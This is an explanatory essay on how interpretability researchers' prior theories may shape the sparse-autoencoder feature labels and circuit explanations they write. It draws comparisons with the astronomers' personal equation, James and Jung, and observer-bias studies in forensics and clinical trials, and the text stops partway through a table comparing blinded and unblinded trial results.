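# The personal equation in AI interpretability: whether researchers' prior theories shape what they see, and how to guard against it

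## What interpretability researchers read, and where judgement enters

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining its internal parts. Developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers, and the resulting network can translate or write code even though nobody designed its internal parts or knows what each number does. Researchers describe in words what they find inside, for example that one part responds to bridges or that a group of parts works out which state a city is in.

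The psychologists William James and Carl Jung warned that people who interpret minds they cannot see directly tend to find what their preconceptions lead them to find. The observer's own contribution to an observation is called the personal equation. The warning may also apply to descriptions of neural networks, so we need to ask how much of a description comes from the network and how much from the researcher's prior theory, meaning what the researcher already believed about how the network works. If the warning does apply, it also matters which precautions help, especially blinding (hiding the expected answer from the person who reads the evidence) and pre-registration (fixing the prediction before looking). *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, already lists cherry-picking and confirmation bias among the causes of an overly optimistic picture of how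 interpretable models are.

### Basic concepts

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and rewrites that list layer by layer. An *activation* is the number a part of the network takes on for a given input. A part might have an activation of 0 at the word "tax" and 7 at the word "bridge". A *neuron* is the smallest part defined by the network's architecture. In an image network, one neuron might be strongly active whenever the picture contains a lamp.

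Most neurons are harder to label than that one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) inspected by hand 50 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, then the AI company Anthropic's mid-sized model, and found that they were typically active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that the network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. A *feature* is a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for checking descriptions of features, describes one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". A *feature label* is the short description that someone attaches to a feature, such as "mathematics" for the first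 and "typos" for the second.

Nobody knows the directions in advance. To find them, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. Write $x$ for the list of activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $w_i$, $b_i$ and $b$ are further numbers that training sets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises

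$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \, \|d_i\|.$$

The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second is large when many features are active at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in their largest autoencoder was one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The second most active was a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, and the third was one for phrases containing "Golden Gate".

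To build a *probe*, a researcher first picks a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, then labels sentences accordingly and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the network's activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes can find only the concepts somebody was already looking for. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that it plays any part in the network's behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat the second claim as a separate inferential step in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

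Researchers can test for that with an *intervention*, in which they change an internal activation and watch the output. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, they copy activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the copied activations carried whatever distinguishes the two prompts. They need not carry the fact that the answer is a city, because both prompts share it.

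A *circuit explanation* is an account of how several parts of a model together compute an output. In the standard example, a model must name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas become active first, and they activate features that promote the answer "Austin".

### From activations to a published label

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a useful example to trace because Templeton and colleagues described most of the steps. They had to decide where to look before they had seen any features, and they chose the middle layer because they "reasoned that it is likely to contain interesting, abstract features". This expectation was sensible, and it shaped what they could find in the network.

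They then trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary, and its size affects how specific the features are. The Golden Gate feature comes from the largest dictionary. One of the features they published from the smallest covers popular tourist attractions in general, and its examples include both the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge. It's hard to say which level of detail is right, and the team conceded that it had no gold-standard method for judging a dictionary. It relied on the training loss (the quantity in the second formula above), having noticed that dictionaries with a low loss tended to contain interpretable features. So a judgement about what looks interpretable played some part in the choice of autoencoder. The training text also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which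 autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chats had one. Hu and colleagues argue from such cases that the measurement choices are part of the evidence, and that even the decision to study features rather than neurons or whole circuits is a hypothesis that needs testing.

Next, researchers have to choose which features to examine. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly twelve million to choose from. The team mainly wrote prompts about concepts of interest and looked at which features were most active on them. For some topics, they asked Claude to write a range of prompts, such as examples of "AIs pretending to be good", and often kept only the features that were active on every prompt in a set and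 inactive on contrasting ones. This is efficient, but a concept nobody thinks of gets no prompt, so its features go unexamined.

The researcher then collects texts on which the chosen feature is active, and must choose how far down the activation range to sample. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this choice in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their pipeline runs a model over 10 million tokens of text, collects 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, asks a language model what the snippets have in common, and then has a model use the answer to tell active from inactive texts. Labels written from the top examples alone were concise and specific but often failed to cover the rest of the feature's range. Sampling evenly across the range sometimes gave labels too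 broad to mean much. Practice in 2026 still varies. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), GPT-5 wrote each label from only the 15 highest-scoring responses, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus another five from each quarter of the activation range.

The Golden Gate feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge, while its weaker ones include other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Someone who believes that a feature stands for one clean concept will be inclined to treat the weak activations as noise. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak activations to mean little, but they also listed the possibility that their labels were slightly off.

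The reader then goes through the snippets, looks for what they share and writes it down. According to Sharkey and colleagues, this step "relies on human prior beliefs", and the danger is that readers project familiar concepts onto a network that may be using unfamiliar ones. The Golden Gate feature leaves little room for projection, because the snippets contain the name of the bridge. Another feature from the same work, which was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a short Python program, left more to judgement. A label such as "typos in Python" would have fitted, but the team found that the feature was also active on the same bug in C and Scheme. It was not active on the typo in ordinary English prose. "Typos in code" would have fitted all these results, but the team then tried division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no typo, and the feature was active there too. They settled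 on a broad variety of errors in code, adding that they had not shown it to cover all of them. For each test, somebody had to think of a rival label and build a case that would distinguish it from the current one.

To test the Golden Gate label more formally, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand activations from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored high. This checks whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The team found it harder to measure whether the feature is active when the concept is present, because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature was strongly active each time. Finally, they fixed the feature at ten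 times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention is good evidence because the team had written the label from texts where the feature was active and then tested it on a prompt where it was not. Still, people choose the tests and decide what counts as passing, and someone who already believes a label can easily choose tests that it will pass.

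Models now do much of the labelling and grading. Kim and colleagues object that this is circular, because one model writes the label, another scores it, and no true answer exists to check either against. Different labelling models have different priors and often give contradictory labels for the same feature. People typically inspect around a hundred features by hand, from dictionaries that usually hold between 16,384 and 262,144. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reduces the circularity a little by testing each label on separate articles with a different model. But Kim and colleagues caution that agreement between models can come from shared biases.

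Judgement also enters when researchers choose what to publish. Templeton and colleagues introduced the Golden Gate feature as one of four they had selected for their straightforward interpretations, and said the four were not representative. To support a general claim, they compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. They also acknowledged selecting a circuit-like example, in which the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features that mattered most for the answer "Sacramento" were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which match the steps a person would take. They called this "a somewhat cherry-picked example", since with a different comparison word the method could pick out vaguer features related to trivia questions or places.

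### Circuits leave more to the reader

To explain a circuit, a researcher has to label every part and then find a story that connects them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a graph of the features that contribute to one output, then prune it. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one such graph. The post's author spent several days annotating the Dallas graph by hand.

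Most of that time goes on deciding which features belong together and what to call each group. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe all earlier work of this kind as relying on "ad-hoc human interpretation", and they automated both jobs. On the Dallas type of question, they also scored human and model-written labels by how well a model could use them to predict each group's behaviour, with 1 as a perfect score. Labels for what makes a group active scored almost the same, at 0.78 for human labels and 0.77 for model-written ones. Labels for a group's effect on the output scored 0.65 and 0.81 respectively. Some of that gap may come from selection, since the pipeline generates several candidate labels and keeps the one that scores best, but a label still can't be treated as ground truth just because a person wrote it.

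Circuit papers also show less of how their conclusions were reached. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers guessing at a part's function, designing an experiment, revising the guess, and repeating the process until they are satisfied. The papers usually report only the final description.

### Looked for, seen, reported

"Bias" is too imprecise a word here, because an expectation can affect research at quite different points. Brewer and Lambert (2001), in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, made the same complaint about the philosophy of science, where people had argued for decades over whether theory alters what scientists perceive. They traced the influence of theory through attention, perception, interpretation, data production, memory and communication. For interpretability, three questions cover most of the ways an expectation can enter.

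Expectation can affect what researchers look for. In 1978 the astronomer James Christy noticed that Pluto had a fuzzy bump in some photographs. The bump was a moon, and he then found it on older photographs, many of which he had already examined carefully for another purpose. In interpretability, expectation can affect which layers researchers study and which targeted prompts and probes they use. The labels found this way can be accurate, but researchers can miss things they didn't search for.

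Researchers' theories might change what they see, so that two people with different theories label the same snippets differently. Brewer and Lambert found that theory strongly affects perception only when the evidence is ambiguous or degraded, or the judgement is difficult. For example, for some fifty years after Galileo, astronomers with weak telescopes drew Saturn with moons or handles, and none drew a ring. Theory has much less effect on how people read a needle pointing to 10 on a clear dial. Twenty snippets that all name the Golden Gate Bridge are nearly that clear, but snippets for more abstract concepts can be much more ambiguous. Brewer and Lambert argue that interpretation is more open to theory than perception is, and writing a label involves both.

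Researchers' prior theories may also affect what they report. The physicist Robert Millikan stated that his paper on the charge of the electron included all his data, yet it leaves out over half of the observations in his notebooks. Readers of an interpretability paper similarly need to know how many other features someone read and failed to label before choosing the ones in the paper. Even if every label is right, the selection can mislead readers about how many features have a clear label.

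## The personal equation in astronomy and psychology

The term "personal equation" comes from astronomy, where it meant a difference between observers that astronomers could measure in fractions of a second. Psychologists later applied the term to something much harder to measure. Labelling features partly resembles both cases, so it helps to know what worked for the astronomers and why the psychologists could not simply copy it.

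### Two observers at Greenwich

In January 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because the two men disagreed about when stars crossed a wire. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) describes the method they were both supposed to use. The telescope had five vertical wires in its field of view, and a clock beat once a second. As a star drifted towards a wire, the observer counted the beats, noted the star's distance from the wire at the last beat before it crossed and at the next beat, and converted the two distances into a fraction of a second. For example, a star three units short of the wire at beat 12 and seven units past it at beat 13 crossed at 12.3 seconds. The observer then averaged the times for all five wires.

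Maskelyne believed the method was accurate to about a tenth of a second, but Kinnebrook's times were 0.8 seconds later than his. The discrepancy was serious because the observatory set its clock by these readings, and estimates of longitude depended on the clock. Maskelyne couldn't believe that anyone using the method properly would be so far off, so he decided that Kinnebrook had fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own".

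Neither man could find out the true moment, so we know only the difference between their times. Maskelyne took his own as the standard. Mollon and Perkins could still check each man's readings for consistency, because an erratic observer produces uneven intervals between one wire and the next. The typical spread of those intervals (the median standard deviation) was 269 milliseconds for Maskelyne in May 1794, 353 for Kinnebrook that autumn and 461 a year later, by which time Kinnebrook was rounding most of his readings. So Kinnebrook was more erratic than Maskelyne as well as later. But this check can't detect a constant delay, because someone who is exactly 0.8 seconds late at every wire still gets all four intervals right.

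Kinnebrook may also have lost his job for other reasons. His letters home describe a broken telescope wire, Maskelyne's displeasure at his writing to the astronomer William Herschel, and pressure to marry a woman Maskelyne recommended. He declined, and Maskelyne dismissed him within a fortnight. The letters resurfaced only in 1985. When announcing a new article on the case, *A Vitious Way of Observing*, the historian of psychology Christopher Green (2025) pointed out that the textbook version had relied entirely on Maskelyne's account.

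About twenty years after the dismissal, the astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel took up the case and compared his timings with those of other practised observers. He was more than a second ahead of one of them, a bigger gap than that between Maskelyne and Kinnebrook. In 1823 he reported an "involuntary constant difference" between observers. The historian Christoph Hoffmann (2007) notes that Bessel never called it the personal equation. Astronomers used "equation" to mean a correction that brings regularity out of irregular readings, as William Whewell explained in his 1858 history of the sciences. Hoffmann also stresses that the error resisted any deliberate effort to remove it. If so, Maskelyne's diagnosis of a bad method was probably wrong, or at least incomplete, and telling an observer to be more careful would not have helped much.

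Astronomers tried to reduce or correct for the personal equation by training observers, taking repeated readings, and comparing pairs of observers so that they could subtract the difference. They also built chronographs, which recorded times in a way that left less to individual judgement. But comparing two observers, as at Greenwich, gives only the difference between them. In *Variability of Personal Equation*, Rogers described an apparatus that measured a single observer's error. One wire moved past another, and the observer broke an electric circuit when the two appeared to meet. The apparatus determined the true instant independently, which showed how early or late the observer was.

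Sonu Shamdasani's *Jung and the Making of Modern Psychology* (2003) reports that Bessel found the difference between observers varied over further experiments, so such measurements needed repeating. But astronomers could subtract an observer's lateness without knowing its cause. The 0.8-second difference still has no complete explanation. Mollon and Perkins estimate that switching attention between eye and ear takes around 300 milliseconds, so even if two observers switched in opposite directions, that would explain only part of the difference.

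### What averaging leaves behind

The psychologist James McKeen Cattell explained in *On Errors of Observation* (1893) why repeated readings are a weak remedy. Averaging shrinks variable errors, which scatter readings on both sides of the truth, but it does not reduce constant errors, which push every reading the same way.

Suppose a star crosses the wire at exactly 10.0 seconds, and ten observers record 10.1, 10.5, 10.3, 10.2, 10.4, 10.3, 10.6, 10.0, 10.4 and 10.2. The mean, 10.3, looks precise because its standard error (the standard deviation of 0.18 divided by the square root of ten) is only about 0.06 seconds. But it is 0.3 seconds late, because these observers tend to record the crossing late. With a thousand such observers, the standard error would fall to about 0.006 seconds, but the mean would still be close to 10.3.

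Many people in Cattell's day thought that combining several observers would solve the problem, because one person's constant error would offset another's. That works for the part of the error that differs between people. In modern notation, if $m$ observers take $n$ readings each, the expected squared error of the overall mean is

$$c^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{mn}$$

where $c$ is the error that all the observers share, $\sigma_p$ is the spread of their personal offsets around it, and $\sigma_e$ is the scatter of one person's readings. Extra readings per person shrink only the term with $\sigma_e$. Extra people shrink the term with $\sigma_p$ as well. Neither affects $c$. Cattell thought it very unlikely that $c$ was zero, because people's perceptions and movements are more uniform than variable. He was confident that even the pooled readings of all astronomers would keep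 a constant error, though he believed that psychologists could measure it.

Voting on feature labels has the same weakness. Suppose a feature has a correct but unfamiliar description and a wrong but familiar one, and each reader independently has a 70% chance of picking the familiar one. A majority of eleven readers will then pick it about 92% of the time, and adding readers would make the wrong label look more secure. This is why adding more models can't easily address Kim and colleagues' worry that labelling models may agree because they share biases.

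Cattell made two other complaints about his own field that also apply to labelling. He gave only limited credit to the results of some well-known experiments on comparing stimuli because the observers had known beforehand how the stimuli were related, which is an early argument for blinding. He also distrusted experiments in which observers decided for themselves when a difference between two lights was "just noticeable". Two researchers in one laboratory, using much the same methods, put the just noticeable difference for red at 1/76 and 1/14 of the light. Whether a feature is "interpretable" or a label "fits" is a similarly loose judgement unless somebody sets the standard beforehand.

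### James's three warnings

In astronomy the personal equation was a number, but William James used the term more loosely in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Discussing attempts to learn about the human mind by studying animals, infants and what he called savages, he described interpreting their mental states as "wild work" in which the investigator's personal equation largely determines the conclusions. In his examples, an observer shocked by a people's behaviour reports that they have no moral feeling, and someone who hears a child speak of himself in the third person assumes that the child has no self-consciousness. Shamdasani points out that in 1927 Jung similarly took this habit of speech as clear proof that the child's psychology is impersonal. As Shamdasani reads him, James meant that investigators see what their preconceptions lead them to expect. Rogers could compare an observer's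 key press with a known instant, but nobody had an independent record of what the child was thinking.

James described a separate problem, the *psychologist's fallacy*, in which psychologists confuse their own standpoint with that of the mental state they are describing. They may assume that the thought they are studying knows an object in the same way they do, or that a mental state is aware of itself as they are aware of it, including its relations to other things. The error comes from being outside the mind in question and knowing more than it does, so even a psychologist with no unusual temperament or favourite theory can make it.

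Interpretability researchers are in a similar position. Someone who labels a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" knows the bridge as something people drive across, and can easily credit the feature with more of that knowledge than the evidence supports. Researchers risk the second form of the fallacy when a probe succeeds, since the network may not use the relation they found.

James's third warning was about language. When people have a word for a group of phenomena, they tend to suppose that it names a single thing behind them. James credited this point to empiricist writers and added the opposite error. When people have no word for something, they tend to overlook it, even if they would have noticed it had they grown up with a name for it. Templeton and colleagues examined a feature for errors in code that shows how this could happen in labelling. The word "typo" already existed, but no ordinary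 word covers the broader pattern the team eventually found.

James thought that everyday speech did even worse damage in another way. We name a thought after its object, so we assume that the thought is built like the object, and that a thought of several things is made of several separate pieces. He accused the English psychologists who followed Locke and Hume, and the Germans who followed Herbart, of constructing whole minds out of such pieces. A sparse autoencoder also rewrites activations as a sum of separate features, which researchers then name one by one. This may describe the network well, and interventions can provide evidence for it that Locke couldn't get. But having separate words for bridges and for San Francisco isn't evidence that the network keeps them separate.

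These warnings call for different precautions. A second observer with different preconceptions may well expose the first observer's personal equation. But the second observer is much less likely to notice something neither has a word for, or to expose the psychologist's fallacy, since both are looking from outside. In the formula above, these last two kinds of error would mostly belong to $c$.

### Candour as a remedy

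James thought no one could lay down rules in advance for guarding against the personal equation. He advised investigators to use their best judgment and be as candid as they could. He didn't ask them to set their theories aside, because he believed comparative observations usually had to test an existing hypothesis to be definite.

James said that the only safeguard for observation in general, including introspection, was the eventual consensus of later knowledge. He meant a consistent system in which later findings correct earlier ones. This is a stronger safeguard than agreement among similar observers, who, as Cattell pointed out, can share the same errors. The introspective psychologists never achieved such a system. According to Shamdasani, their failure to settle whether people can think without mental images did much to discredit introspection.

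James put candour into practice in his 1909 "Report on Mrs. Piper's Hodgson-Control". Leonora Piper was an American medium. *Leonora Piper*, a sympathetic account in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, describes an early group of her sitters. Twelve heard only unknown names or trivial talk, but fifteen others received information that James believed she could not have obtained by normal means. James did not have time to continue, so he arranged for Richard Hodgson, who had a reputation for exposing frauds, to take over the investigation. Hodgson's work with Piper converted him to spiritualism. Soon after he died in 1905, Piper began to deliver messages that supposedly came from him. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hodgson, Richard (1855-1905)*, James received the detailed records of these sittings, up to the beginning of 1908, to examine.

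According to Shamdasani, James told his readers about his involvement with Piper, his opinion of her powers and everything else that might bias his report, and asked them to make allowances. James's idea of the personal equation included an investigator's theoretical preconceptions, personal acquaintance with the people under study, and "will to believe".

Readers of such a disclosure learn which way to adjust but not how far. An astronomer can subtract 0.8 seconds, but nobody knows how much to subtract for a will to believe. James could also disclose only the biases he knew about. Shamdasani calls sagacity and candour "slender grounds" for a science, because everything then depends on the integrity of the psychologist. Pre-registration can be seen as a successor to candour that relies less on self-knowledge. Still, researchers could easily state in a paper on feature labels what they hoped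 to find, and readers would benefit from knowing.

### Jung's attempt to explain the observer

The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung adopted James's sense of the term and tried to turn it into a theory. In *Psychological Types* (1921) he argued that the personal equation begins with observation, because "one sees what one can best see oneself". It matters more when observers communicate what they saw, and still more when they interpret it, since general concepts always partly reflect the person who forms them. He made an exception for psychologists who use only instruments such as the chronoscope, which measures very short times, but remarked that they would not collect many psychological facts that way. He thought complete objectivity was impossible and asked only that observers not see too subjectively.

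The tasks in labelling a feature fall along the same scale, from reading off an activation, to describing what the snippets that activate it most have in common, to explaining what the feature does in the network.

Jung thought that a preconception can sometimes help people see. He used the biblical image of a man who notices the mote, or speck, in his brother's eye while a beam is lodged in his own. The beam may hinder his sight, but the mote is really there, and the beam may even be what enables him to spot it. He goes wrong if he builds a general theory on the mote. Jung concluded that an interpretation's agreement with the facts supports it only for the particular field under study. Similarly, a researcher who believes that networks plan ahead may be the best person to find a planning circuit, but finding one would not show that the network usually works by planning.

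Jung's main examples were the theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. In a 1917 work, he had explained a single case convincingly in Freud's terms, as a matter of love, and then just as convincingly in Adler's, as a matter of power. This is *underdetermination*, where several explanations fit the same evidence. Jung thought each man drew his material from cases that proved his theory, and that each was therefore right about some people but wrong to generalise to everyone.

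To explain why theorists differ, Jung proposed eight personality types: people are either introverted or extraverted, and one of four functions (thinking, feeling, sensation or intuition) predominates in each of them. Psychologists who assume that everyone shares their own type's psychology will be right about at most one type of the eight. Jung therefore required observers to know their own personalities, which he thought also meant freeing themselves from collective opinion. Cattell's argument supports this second demand, because collective opinion is a likely source of shared error. But shared errors are also the hardest to discover by examining oneself, because the people nearby have them too.

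Jung held that the types of Friedrich Schiller, Friedrich Nietzsche and James had limited what they could say about types, and it's hard to see why his own type wouldn't have limited him too. We can't use his scheme to work out his bias unless we already trust it, and if we use someone else's, we need to know that person's type, and so on without end. Shamdasani observes that Jung left his own type out of the book, so readers had no key to his personal equation, whereas James had supplied one for his report on Piper. Jung had, however, called himself an introvert in letters to his colleague Hans Schmid.

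In 1922 Beatrice Hinkle, who had been Jung's most prominent advocate in the United States, published a rival scheme that divided introverts and extraverts into three groups each. By Jung's reasoning, their disagreement should come from their own psychological types, but identifying those types requires choosing between Jung's scheme and Hinkle's. In 1937 the Dutch psychiatrist J. van der Hoop, whom Jung had once analysed, proposed another typology and used Jung's type to explain the faults in Jung's work.

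After the behaviourist J. B. Watson attacked Jung's *Psychological Types* in a review, James Oppenheim, who popularised Jung's work, replied that Watson was an extraverted thinker and Jung an introverted one. This may have been true, but it did not answer Watson's complaint that the book rested on unsupported assumptions. If a theory's defenders can dismiss any critics by pointing to their personality type, criticism can no longer correct the theory.

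The personal equation can be misused in the same way in interpretability. If a critic says "You found a feature for deception because you expected one," that is a reason to run another test, which the label may pass. The critic should say what result would show the accusation to be wrong.

By 1935 Jung was calling his contribution to psychology a "subjective confession", and he argued that psychologists contribute to an objective psychology to the extent that they admit their prejudices. His position is close to James's candour and has the same limits.

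### What depends on studying minds

Much of the argument applies to any observer. Astronomers had to deal with constant error in timing stars before psychologists met it in studying the mind. Geologists and doctors can also pick favourable cases, or miss something they have no word for. James regarded the difficulty of introspection as "simply that of all observation of whatever kind".

Jung's regress is a more specific problem, which arises because a theory of how psychologists think has to cover the psychologist who proposes it. An account of how a language model adds two numbers isn't a theory about the researcher, so people can test it without knowing anything about the researcher's personality. The separation between researcher and subject is less clear when one language model labels another's features, because the labeller is then the same kind of system as the one it describes. Even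 then, whether changing an activation changes the answer doesn't depend on which model wrote the label.

James's version of the psychologist's fallacy requires a mind with its own point of view. A weaker version requires only a system that may sort its inputs differently from the way we would, so it applies to neural networks whether or not they have any experience. Researchers who study networks have a large advantage over anyone trying to interpret an infant, because they can record every activation, run the same input again and change one part at a time. They can also build a network whose workings they already know and ask people to interpret it, much as Rogers asked observers to time an event whose true time he had fixed. They can then measure how far off each interpretation is, which James could not do for the observers he criticised.

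## Experiments on observers in other sciences

James illustrated his claim that preconceptions shape what investigators see, but he didn't measure the effect. Measuring it requires changing what observers expect while keeping what they observe the same, or at least recording what they believe before they look. Psychologists, forensic scientists, medical researchers and social scientists have all tried one or the other, and the effect is real in some settings and hard to find in others.

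### Rats with a reputation

In 1963, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave twelve psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain, to train to run a maze. They told six students that their rats had been bred to be good at running mazes, and told the other six to expect poor performance for genetic reasons. The students who were told they had good maze runners reported significantly faster learning.

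The rats came from one strain and the experimenters chose what each student was told, so breeding can't explain the difference. But expectation varied between students, so the relevant sample size is the twelve students rather than the sixty rats.

We also can't tell from the result how the expectation worked, because the same students trained the rats and kept the records. Students who thought their rats were gifted may have handled them more patiently, in which case the rats really learned faster and the reports were accurate. Or the students may have scored unclear runs in the rats' favor, which would be an error of observation.

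A feature's activation on a given text is the same whoever looks at it, so someone reading a feature can't affect the evidence in the first way. But researchers who write their own test prompts are in a position more like the students', because their choice of prompts affects the results, which they may then record correctly.

### One DNA mixture and nineteen analysts

*Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) is a better comparison for an expert's judgement of fixed evidence. A DNA mixture contains material from several people. The analyst sees a chart of peaks, each marking a genetic variant in the sample, and has to judge whether a suspect's variants are among them. This is difficult when the contributors' peaks overlap or some are faint.

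The DNA mixture came from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had accepted a plea bargain and named other men, who denied involvement. State law required corroboration of his testimony, so the prosecution needed the DNA result. If the analysts had excluded the suspects, or even called the evidence inconclusive, the court would most likely not have admitted the testimony. The analysts on the case concluded that they could not exclude the suspects.

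Dror and Hampikian gave the same charts, with the DNA profiles of the victim and three suspects, to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. The analysts worked on real cases in the same accredited government laboratory, followed the same guidelines, and averaged about nine years' experience. One agreed that the suspect of interest could not be excluded, four called the evidence inconclusive, and twelve excluded him.

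This disagreement is good evidence that reading such a mixture involves personal judgement, because the experts had the same training, written rules and charts, and were given no account of the crime that might have swayed them. The paper also cites exercises by John Butler of NIST, the US standards institute, in which many laboratories analysed identical data. The laboratories' statistics for how strongly the evidence pointed to a person ranged from 1 in 434,600 to about 1 in $10^{15}$.

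The evidence that context caused the original conclusion is weaker. According to the science magazine BlueSci (2012), only two analysts had worked with the case information. Chance alone does not explain their answer well, since only one of the 17 other analysts gave it. But nobody had randomly chosen those two to see the information, and they may have differed from the 17 in other ways, such as working in a laboratory that was slower to exclude people. Also, if the case attracted attention because its DNA result already looked doubtful, a fresh panel would probably have disagreed with that result whatever the first analysts had known.

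Earlier fingerprint research, which Dror and Hampikian summarise, avoids some of these problems. Examiners judged the same prints again in a different context, for example after hearing that the suspect had confessed, and some changed their conclusions. Differences in training or laboratory rules can't explain these changes, because each examiner's judgments were compared with their own earlier ones.

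Dror and Hampikian limit their claim to DNA mixtures. They cite research in which context had the most influence when the evidence was ambiguous or complex, and little when it was clear, as with a complete profile from one person. Brewer and Lambert reached much the same conclusion about perception in general.

### Assessors who know who got the treatment

Medical trials offer far more data. Researchers assign patients at random to a new treatment or a comparison, and assessors then judge the outcomes. If the assessors know who received which treatment, their hopes for the new one may affect their judgments. In some trials, one assessor who knows and one who doesn't judge the same patients, which comes close to an experiment on the assessors themselves.

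Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial they computed an odds ratio, which is the odds of failure in the treated group divided by the odds of failure in the control group. A value below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors':

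$$\text{ratio of odds ratios} = \frac{OR_{\text{unblinded}}}{OR_{\text{blinded}}}$$

The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), meaning that the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by an average of 36% in the treatment's favour.

In the median trial, changing the verdict on only about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between blinded and unblinded assessors. Suppose a blinded assessor counts 30 failures among 100 treated patients and 40 among 100 controls. The odds ratio is (30/70) ÷ (40/60), or 0.643. Now suppose an unblinded assessor agrees on 97% of the patients but counts six of the treated failures as successes. The odds ratio falls to (24/76) ÷ (40/60), or 0.474, which is about 0.74 times the blinded assessor's figure and makes the treatment look considerably better.

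Actual agreement was lower, at a median of 78% in the trials that supplied the data. Much of the disagreement was presumably what Cattell called variable error, but the rest leaned in one direction and distorted the results. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups. They were generous to both groups, but more so to patients who had received the treatment under test.

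High agreement between observers is poor protection against bias. In a review of trials that scored outcomes on a scale, such as the severity of an illness, the trial with the largest observer bias used a scale on which observers normally agree very well (intraclass correlation 0.87, where 1 is perfect).

Every trial in the 2012 review had some other difference between the blinded and unblinded assessments that might have mattered, such as a delay between them or one assessor working from photographs. The assessors' predispositions also varied. In 15 of the 21 trials the unblinded result was more favourable to the treatment, but in some it was less favourable, and extremely so in a trial comparing an oral drug for an eye infection with the intravenous version. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore warn against using 36% as a correction factor, as an astronomer might subtract 0.8 seconds.

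To guard against their own expectations, they also had colleagues score the trials for subjectivity and possible confounders using copies with every comparison between blinded and unblinded results blanked out.

### Why larger comparisons find less

A much larger kind of study had a different result. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, compared trials with and without blinding, using the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Moustgaard and colleagues found no evidence of an average difference in treatment effect, whether patients, healthcare providers or outcome assessors were unblinded. They concluded that blinding might matter less than people often believe, or that the limitations of such comparisons might have hidden its effect.

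The results differ largely by method. The first three rows below come from trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes, and the last two come from comparisons between different trials. The figures are from Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, and *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, which covers side effects.

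| Comparison | Outcomes | Unblinded relative to blinded (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Within trials | Subjective, yes or no | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Within trials | Subjective, scored on a scale | Shift of −0.23 standard deviations (−0.40 to −0.06) |
| Within trials | Subjective, time until an event | Hazard ratio multiplied by 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |
| Between trials, four studies pooled | Subjective and objective together | Odds ratio multiplied by 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13) |
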